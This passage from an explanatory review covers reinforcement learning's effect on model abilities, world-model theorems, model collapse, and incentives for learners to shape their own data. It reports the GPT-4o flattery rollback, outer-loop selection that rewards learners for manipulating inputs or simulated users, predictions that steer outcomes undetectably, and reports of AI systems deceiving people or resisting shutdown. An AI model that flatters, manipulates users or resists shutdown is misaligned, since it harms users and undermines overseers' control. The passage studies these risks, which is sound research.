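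But training with tools doesn't always have this effect. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first find out who the director is. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on 200 questions and another to imitate expert solutions to the same 200. Then they had each copy attempt each test question 64 times and counted the distinct sequences of searches.

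The original model used an average of 40.1 different sequences per question, compared with 45.5 after reinforcement learning and 14.7 after imitation. Imitating the fixed data narrowed the model's behaviour, probably because the expert solutions all followed much the same method, and a corpus can preserve variety only if it is varied itself.

Zhai and colleagues' environment was very simple and hardly varied, though it gave the agent feedback on every search. Each question came with ten paragraphs, and the same search always returned the same paragraph.

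Developers can also use an agent's behaviour to widen the range of tasks it trains on. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a method that identifies weaknesses from an agent's failed attempts and generates new tasks that target them in the next round of training, so the tasks adapt to the agent.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers often report that reinforcement learning makes a model much better at mathematics. Yue and colleagues asked whether a model trained this way solves problems that the pretrained model can't solve at all, or only solves the same problems more reliably. They let each model attempt every problem many times and measured pass@k, the proportion of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

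Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts, the pretrained model would almost certainly solve the first problem and would have a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

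Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The table shows their results for one model on 821 competition problems it had not been trained on.

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In another comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition. The pretrained model solved the same 19 and four more.

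Lucky guesses could have inflated the pretrained model's score, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The pretrained model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The programming results were similar, and guessing is very unlikely to produce code that passes every test.

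The evidence that reinforcement learning narrows coverage is weaker than the evidence that it adds little. On MATH500, an easier set of problems, models trained with six different algorithms all had a pass@256 that was 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points higher than the pretrained model's. Loss of variety doesn't fully explain the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling random enough to match the pretrained model's entropy, it still solved fewer problems than the pretrained model over many attempts.

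In the same experiments, a model trained passively on reasoning written by a stronger model solved more problems than the pretrained model at every number of attempts. The new text gave it methods that it hadn't found through its own attempts.

Two other works support the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing abilities. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains in mathematics from training on a single problem, which can hardly have taught the model much mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each. Short training mostly improved the format of the model's answers, though longer training also modestly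 improved its reasoning. But in Yue and colleagues' experiment, longer training reduced the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts, so the case for training longer isn't strong.

Multi-step tasks provide better evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves. On 100 questions that each needed two successive searches, Zhai and colleagues' original model solved 77 within 64 attempts, the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and the copy trained by imitation solved 73. On a single attempt, the original model was slightly ahead of the reinforcement-trained copy, at 36.3% against 33.5%. Reinforcement learning therefore increased coverage and slightly reduced reliability, the opposite of the result in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues also found that their trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, provided that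 each attempt allowed enough turns.

The gain of four questions is small, though. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved five questions that the original didn't and failed one that the original solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, because the split was nine to one, and one at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The experiment used one search tool and one model, which had already been trained to follow instructions.

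Whether a model can solve a problem is also a matter of degree. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. A language model gives almost any sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write a correct answer to any problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on practical numbers of attempts.

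On long tasks, this makes it hard to distinguish selecting an ability from creating one. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps, all of which have to be right, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 80% to 95%. The chance of completing the repair rises from about 1% to 36%. Given 64 attempts, the untrained model would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. If the repair takes 60 steps, however, the untrained model has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding within 64 attempts, while the trained one has a 95% chance. The untrained model was already likely to get each step right, but it would almost never complete the whole task.

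Zhu and colleagues found signs of this. The probabilities the untrained model gave to the trained model's individual actions largely overlapped with those it gave to its own, but whole successful episodes were vastly more probable under the trained model. Some gap is inevitable, because a model tends to give its own output a higher probability than another model does. Zhai and colleagues likewise attribute their gain to reweighting, in which training makes useful strategies more common without adding many new ones. Their trained model used long chains of searches no more often than the original did, but it got correct answers from them more often.

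### Agents and models of the world

A theorem about agents gives another reason to think that acting and predicting are closely related. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can reach a sufficiently wide range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always observe its current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability.

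A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either at the next step or eventually. Harder goals combine these into sequences of up to n parts, or offer a choice between sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If all this holds, anyone who knows how the agent acts for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most:

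|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose an action has an 80% chance of leading to a certain state, and the agent's success rate is always at least 90% of the best possible. The error is at most 0.19 if the agent can handle goals with 11 parts, and at most 0.06 if it can handle goals with 101 parts.

The proof relies on the agent's choices between goals. For example, a stiff door might open with some unknown probability each time the agent pushes it. Before pushing it 100 times, the agent must commit to one of two goals: opening the door more than r times, or opening it r times or fewer. If the door opens about 80% of the time, a competent agent will choose the first goal when r is 60 and the second when r is 95, switching at about r = 80. An observer can therefore estimate the probability from the point where the agent switches, without examining its internal workings.

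Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. To open a door on the next try, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, and the same action could be best whether its chance of working is 80% or 30%. This result doesn't show that a next-token predictor needs no model, because the next-token loss depends on the probabilities themselves. A predictor that gives "skated" 0.3 instead of 0.8 has a higher loss even if "skated" is its first choice both times.

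The theorem shows that the ability to reach goals implies a predictive model, but not that a good predictor is an agent. It also doesn't show that an agent must get its model by interacting, since the result holds for any method of training. In their experiment, Richens and colleagues trained the agent on records of random actions, rather than its own choices, in a world with 20 states. The agent still learned to reach fairly complex goals, and the model they recovered from its behaviour became more accurate as it learned to handle longer goals.

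The theorem has further limits when applied to text. It covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas a text leaves out most of the world. The agent might also contain a model without using it to plan, and might know little about rare events. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for several things, including video generators and simulators. Here it means something that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Predicting the next token amounts to the same thing only where the text records what someone did and what happened as a result.

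Richens and colleagues' proof needs only simple either-or goals and a single agent. They therefore suggest that goal-directed behaviour could explain the evolution of many cognitive abilities without special factors such as uncertain resources or a complex social life. This bears on the environmental complexity thesis, because it attributes the pressure to having many goals, much as Berke and colleagues do for perceptual systems that serve many purposes. But the required model is only as detailed as the environment, so the environment's variety still determines how much there is to learn. An agent in a world with two states could have endless goals and still need to model only those two states.

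### What selection can produce

The two sides of the dispute are closer than they first seem. In current language models, reinforcement learning appears to work mainly by making some existing behaviours more common. But natural selection also acts on variants that already exist, and it can still produce new traits. Whether reinforcement learning can produce new behaviours depends on how far repeated selection can go and whether new variants keep appearing.

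In the 60-step repair, the untrained model would succeed about once in 650,000 attempts, so the training program would almost never have a success to reward. Developers could start with shorter repairs or reward partial progress, but the model must still get some things right by itself. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model starting from random weights would practically never find a reward, because it has so many possible outputs. Pretraining makes successes common enough to strengthen. They think pretraining also confines the model, because attempts that depart far from what it learned there are usually nonsense and earn nothing.

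Silver and Sutton give examples where interaction went much further. AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero discovered strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play. In these domains, a program can reliably check each result, and the learner can make an enormous number of attempts. Few tasks outside mathematics, games and software meet both conditions.

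Earlier reinforcement learning systems got a great deal of feedback in narrow domains. Silver and Sutton write that these systems never moved from closed problems to open-ended ones, and that agents trained on human data gained a much wider range of abilities. They want experience to become the main source of improvement, but by their account the breadth of today's language models came from text.

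## Training in which a model's outputs return as inputs

Some ways of training and using language models fall between pretraining, where outputs never affect later inputs, and reinforcement learning on tasks, where they do. For example, a model may reason in its own words before it predicts a token from a corpus, or learn from web pages that an earlier model wrote. These cases differ in whether outputs change later inputs, how long the change lasts, and whether training rewards the model for causing it.

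| Case | Inputs that the outputs change | How long the change lasts | Does training reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | None | – | No |
| Ordinary generation with frozen weights | The rest of the text and the user's replies | One conversation | No, because no training takes place |
| Reasoning before predicting a corpus token | The model's own context | One prediction | Yes, if the reasoning improves the prediction |
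| Model-written text in later corpora | The training data of later models | Months or years | Not through the next-token loss |
| Selecting model versions by users' responses | What users ask and how they react | From one reply to many versions | Yes, if the responses that count come after the change |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | Later observations | Usually one episode | Yes, if it leads to success |

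The last column matters most for what a model learns, because training has no tendency to produce effects that nothing rewards.

### Generation with frozen weights

When a trained model writes text, it continues from its own earlier output, with no corpus to correct its choices. In a conversation, its words also affect what the user types next. But its weights stay the same, so nothing that happens in one conversation makes any behaviour more likely in the next.

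If the model's probabilities matched those of the corpus exactly, its passages would vary in the same way as those in the corpus, and its own output would rarely give it an unfamiliar context. Small errors make such contexts more common. Suppose that 1% of the sentences in human stories contradict something earlier in the story, and 2% of the model's sentences do. Over 50 sentences, the chance of at least one contradiction is 39% for the human writers and 64% for the model. After a contradiction, the model has to continue from a context that is less like its training data. It may recover well or badly, but it can't get better at recovering while its weights are frozen.

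### Reasoning about the next token of a corpus

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) combined a fixed corpus with reinforcement learning. They gave a model the beginning of a passage and let it reason in words before guessing what came next. The model made eight attempts at each passage, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the guess exactly matched the text that followed and 0 otherwise. Training then strengthened the reasoning that led to correct guesses.

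The passages came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, and the researchers left out tokens that a small model could easily predict. On the hardest tokens in a separate set of problems, the trained model predicted correctly 23.8% of the time. Before this training, the model was correct 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly and 1.4% when it reasoned first. It had already learned to reason about mathematics, but apparently had not learned to reason about how a mathematical text would continue.

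Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, score the reasoning differently. Their reward for a thought c, given the context and the true next token x, is:

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context)

Here p is the probability the model gives the next token after the thought, and p̄ is the probability that a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights gives it without any thought. If p̄ is 0.20 for "skated" and the thought "people skate on frozen lakes" raises p to 0.50, the reward is ln(0.50/0.20), or about 0.92. If a thought about summer holidays lowers p to 0.10, the reward is about −0.69. The training program compares several thoughts about the same token and makes those with higher rewards more probable. It adjusts the weights only through the thought tokens, with no ordinary next-token loss.

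The two rewards favour different behaviour when a context has several possible continuations. Dong and colleagues' reward favours always guessing the most common one, as does the simple reward for matching the corpus discussed earlier. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that their average reward equals the reduction in next-token loss, so it favours reasoning that leads to accurate probabilities for all the continuations, which is closer to the aim of pretraining.

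Hatamizadeh and colleagues also used more varied text, including academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web pages. They started with a model of 1.7 billion parameters that had already been through ordinary pretraining, and applied the reward at one randomly chosen token per document. Its average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3 to 36.0, compared with 30.9 for a copy given more ordinary pretraining on the same text. After both models received the same further training, the first scored 42.5 and the copy 39.9. They report that the method kept its advantage when the comparison model trained on 35 times as much data to match the amount of computation. These tests measure knowledge and reasoning, but not how well a model responds to new conditions.

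In both methods, the model's output becomes part of the context for a prediction, and training rewards the model for changing that context in useful ways. The output adds no new information, so it can't reveal whether a lake is frozen if the story gives no clue. A predictor with unlimited computation would gain nothing from it, but a real model gains because it can work out in several steps what it couldn't in one. The output affects only that prediction, since the next token still comes from the corpus and the model starts the next prediction from corpus text alone.

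### Model-written text in later corpora

A model's outputs can also affect the data that later models train on. Dalla Riva points out that model-written text enters later corpora and that model-written code becomes part of the infrastructure other people use. Earlier models therefore help create the conditions that a later model has to distinguish. His theorem still applies to the corpus at any one moment, but the environment it describes keeps changing.

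This loop could reduce the variety of text. For example, a rare word might appear once in a corpus of 1,000 words. A model learns the word frequencies perfectly and writes a new corpus of the same length, which replaces the old one. The chance that the word is missing from the new corpus is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero and it never returns. The chance that it disappears within ten rounds is about 84%. Biologists call the same process genetic drift when it removes rare gene variants from small populations.

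In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained language models on text from earlier models over several generations. The models lost rare material first, and their performance got worse. They called this model collapse. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in each round greatly reduced the damage.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that people don't delete the old web each time a model adds to it. They compared replacing the data in each round with accumulating it. In linear regression, the error after n rounds of replacement is n times the error after the first round, because each round adds its own noise. With accumulation, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total, so their noise adds only 1/i² as much to the error as the first round's noise. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, the total error stays within about 1.64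 times the error after the first round. Accumulation also prevented collapse in their experiments with language models and image models.

A model can avoid collapse without improving, however. In the regression example, ten rounds of accumulated data leave the error at 1.55 times its first value, while ten times as much real data would have cut it to roughly a tenth. In theoretical work later in 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. So the reply seems right about disappearing variety, but text that only repeats what earlier models learned doesn't make the environment more complex.

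These calculations assume that everything a model writes is equally likely to enter the next corpus, but in practice people choose what to publish. Suppose a model writes equally often in a plain style and a dramatic one, and people post the dramatic texts twice as often. If each new model learns from the posted texts of the previous one, the share of dramatic text rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. The corpus is fixed during each training run, but over the series of runs, selection favours whatever people prefer to post. This selection rewards outputs for their effects on readers and doesn't particularly favour text that is easy to predict.

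### Selecting versions by users' responses

Developers can make this kind of selection faster and more direct. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because it flattered users too much. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, although some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

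Rating a single reply rewards the model for the reply's immediate effect on the user, but not necessarily for changing what the user asks later. Ratings collected over a longer period could reward that change. For example, two versions of a model might both satisfy users on 80% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones. Half of the first version's requests are easy, so it satisfies users 60% of the time. The second version discourages people from making hard requests, so 90% of its requests are easy and it satisfies users 76% of the time. A company that keeps the version with the higher satisfaction rate will keep the second, although it is no better at either kind of request.

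Selection by users can also improve a model. Dalla Riva argues that competition between models can restore distinctions that pretraining barely rewards, if versions differ and their successors inherit the differences. For example, people would have good reason to stop using a model that confused a deadly mushroom with an edible one.

### A biased guess that makes later targets easier

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when selection among learners leads them to change their own data. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for any change in a learner's data that its own behaviour causes. In the paper's simplest test, a prediction task, a learner can do well either by predicting accurately or by making the task easier.

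At every step, the learner guesses two numbers without receiving any input. Both are drawn from bell curves centred on zero, the first with variance σ² and the second with variance 1. But if the learner's previous guess for the second number was above 0.5, the first number is exactly 0. The loss is the squared error, so the best guesses for the present step are both 0.

A biased guess can still reduce total loss over time. With σ² = 1, a learner that always guesses 0 for both numbers has an average total loss of 1 + 1 = 2. A learner that guesses just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its loss on that number. But this guess removes the variation in the first number from the next step onward, so the learner has no loss on the first number and its average total is about 1.25.

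Ordinary gradient descent doesn't exploit this, because it responds only to the present loss and the benefit arrives one step later. On average, the present loss pulls the second guess back towards 0. A learner may drift above 0.5 by chance, but nothing keeps it there.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it compares the learners' losses on the last step and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happened to guess above 0.5 just before the last step has an easier target on that step, so it tends to have a low loss and get copied.

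Learners almost never adopted the biased guess without an outer loop, but large populations with one often did, especially when the intervals between comparisons were short. Krueger and colleagues measured success by accurate prediction in both cases. Large populations make it more likely that some learner will develop the bias by chance, and short intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to copy it.

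The second test uses rewards instead of prediction errors. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers its present reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to consider only the present reward, which is always higher if they defect. Without an outer loop, the agents learned to defect, but population-based training again led many of them to cooperate. When the researchers replaced it with an outer loop that used a policy gradient on the total reward over an interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, so a longer horizon was enough to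 produce cooperation.

Population-based training produced some cooperation even when the interval was a single step, so a longer time horizon can't fully explain it. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperators tend to have higher present rewards. Both the outer loop and Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, can pick up on this correlation. A Q-learning agent with no outer loop mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs that used a specially chosen starting memory and state. Without those starting conditions, the agents always defected. Still, the result shows that a learner designed to ignore the future may not always do so.

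Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by swapping contexts. They placed each learner in its own copy of the environment and moved every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that biased its guess made the task easier for the next learner to arrive. Suppose a biased learner and an honest one swap copies after every step in the prediction task with σ² = 1. The biased learner's loss is 2.25 because it arrives where the first number still varies, while the honest learner's loss is 1 because it arrives where that number is fixed. The outer loop now favours the honest learner.

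In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was in small populations with very short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time once swapping was used.

It failed in a third experiment, which used a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system learned by ordinary gradient descent to predict which article each user would click. Displaying an article increased that user type's interest in similar ones, and user types that liked what they saw visited more often. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each. In one of the two conditions they compared, an outer loop copied the most accurate learners every ten steps.

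The outer loop made the systems more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and it sped up changes in who used the service. Within a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single user type. The extra change appeared only with systems that were more than 60% accurate, so a system may have to predict fairly well before it can benefit from changing its users. Swapping had little effect on these changes, and without the outer loop it mainly hindered learning. Krueger and colleagues think it did so because the copies of the service had diverged, so a good recommendation in one was no longer good in another.

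The users in this experiment changed because the researchers had programmed them to, so the results don't measure how much a real service changes people. The three experiments show that selection among learners can reward an effect that each learner's own training ignores. A company that compares versions of a language model by users' later behaviour runs an outer loop of this sort. It would normally compare far fewer versions than the hundreds of learners in Krueger and colleagues' larger populations, which should weaken the effect, but each version can affect many more people.

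### Keeping the effects of predictions out of training

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to rule out such incentives through consequence-invariant training, in which neither the data nor the training signal may depend on the effects of deploying the predictor's answers. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Developers may not reward it, or choose between saved versions of it, based on what happened after people used its predictions. The outer loops in Krueger and colleagues' experiments would break this rule.

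The predictor may still forecast its own effects. Suppose that forecasting a 5% chance of a bank run would keep depositors calm and the chance at 5%, while forecasting 90% would cause a panic that raises the chance to 90%. Either forecast would be accurate if issued. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to estimate what would happen after each one, and a separate program to choose between them using explicit criteria that people can inspect. Developers may later add the outcome, as an ordinary observation, to a new dataset for a new training run.

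Their formal definition uses symmetries, which are rearrangements of possible futures that leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if applying a symmetry to a predictor never changes its score, and if the rearranged predictors change during training with the same probabilities as the originals.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a point on a line that moves one step left or right. The chance of a step to the right equals the published prediction of that chance, as long as the prediction is between 25% and 75%. Any prediction in this range is therefore correct, and a predictor could steer the point towards position 10 by predicting 75% when the point is left of 10 and 25% when it is right of 10. No measure of accuracy would detect the steering. But the situation is the same if we exchange left and right, so a consequence-invariant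 predictor that gives 75% at position 4 must give 25% at position −4. It can't steer towards 10 from both places, but it could still steer towards 0, because exchanging left and right leaves 0 where it is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they require the training process to be symmetric, rather than every predictor it produces.

They claim that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. By "dangerous" they mean one that would raise the odds of some specified harm above a chosen limit, even with a guardrail that withholds answers it expects to be harmful. They prove that at any point in training:

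probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar losses, R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply this share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof's conclusion depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a chatbot can harm 100 people over 100 conversational turns each only if the guardrail misjudges every turn. If each misjudgement had a 1% probability and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so one flaw could cause thousands of related mistakes, and the true probability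 could be far higher. They argue that C is small because nothing in training favours harmful effects. This is plausible, but they assume a limit on C rather than derive one, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

The argument also holds only if the dataset was not chosen to cause harm and an ideal predictor trained on it would be safe behind the guardrail. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, or people misusing accurate predictions. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the system rather than a finished design, so there are no experiments on it yet.

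They think removing feedback is not enough, because a model can acquire human drives from text alone. They write that "Pretraining to imitate human constructions plausibly leads to imitating human drives", and give self-preservation as an example. Much of a corpus is written by or about people who try to stay alive, win arguments and get what they want, and a model may have to keep track of their goals to predict their words well. When the model generates text, its predictions of what such a person would do become its own actions, and its outputs begin to affect its inputs. It could therefore pursue goals when it is used, even though pretraining never rewarded it for influencing anything.

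The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Bengio and colleagues cite reports of AI systems that deceived people or resisted being shut down, but developers usually train such systems further after pretraining, so the reports can't show that imitation alone was responsible. Bengio and colleagues themselves think that rewarding a model for pleasing human evaluators makes the problem worse.

Bengio and colleagues propose to address this by changing the form of the data. If someone has written "I must not let them switch me off", an ordinary language model learns to produce that sentence in similar contexts. Their predictor would instead receive a record that a certain person wrote the sentence on a certain date, and would estimate the probability of various explanations, including that the person meant it. It would also be trained from scratch rather than from an existing language model.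 The method requires the predictor to learn the difference between a claim being true and someone having made it, even on subjects where nearly all of its data are claims. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that developers would have to test.
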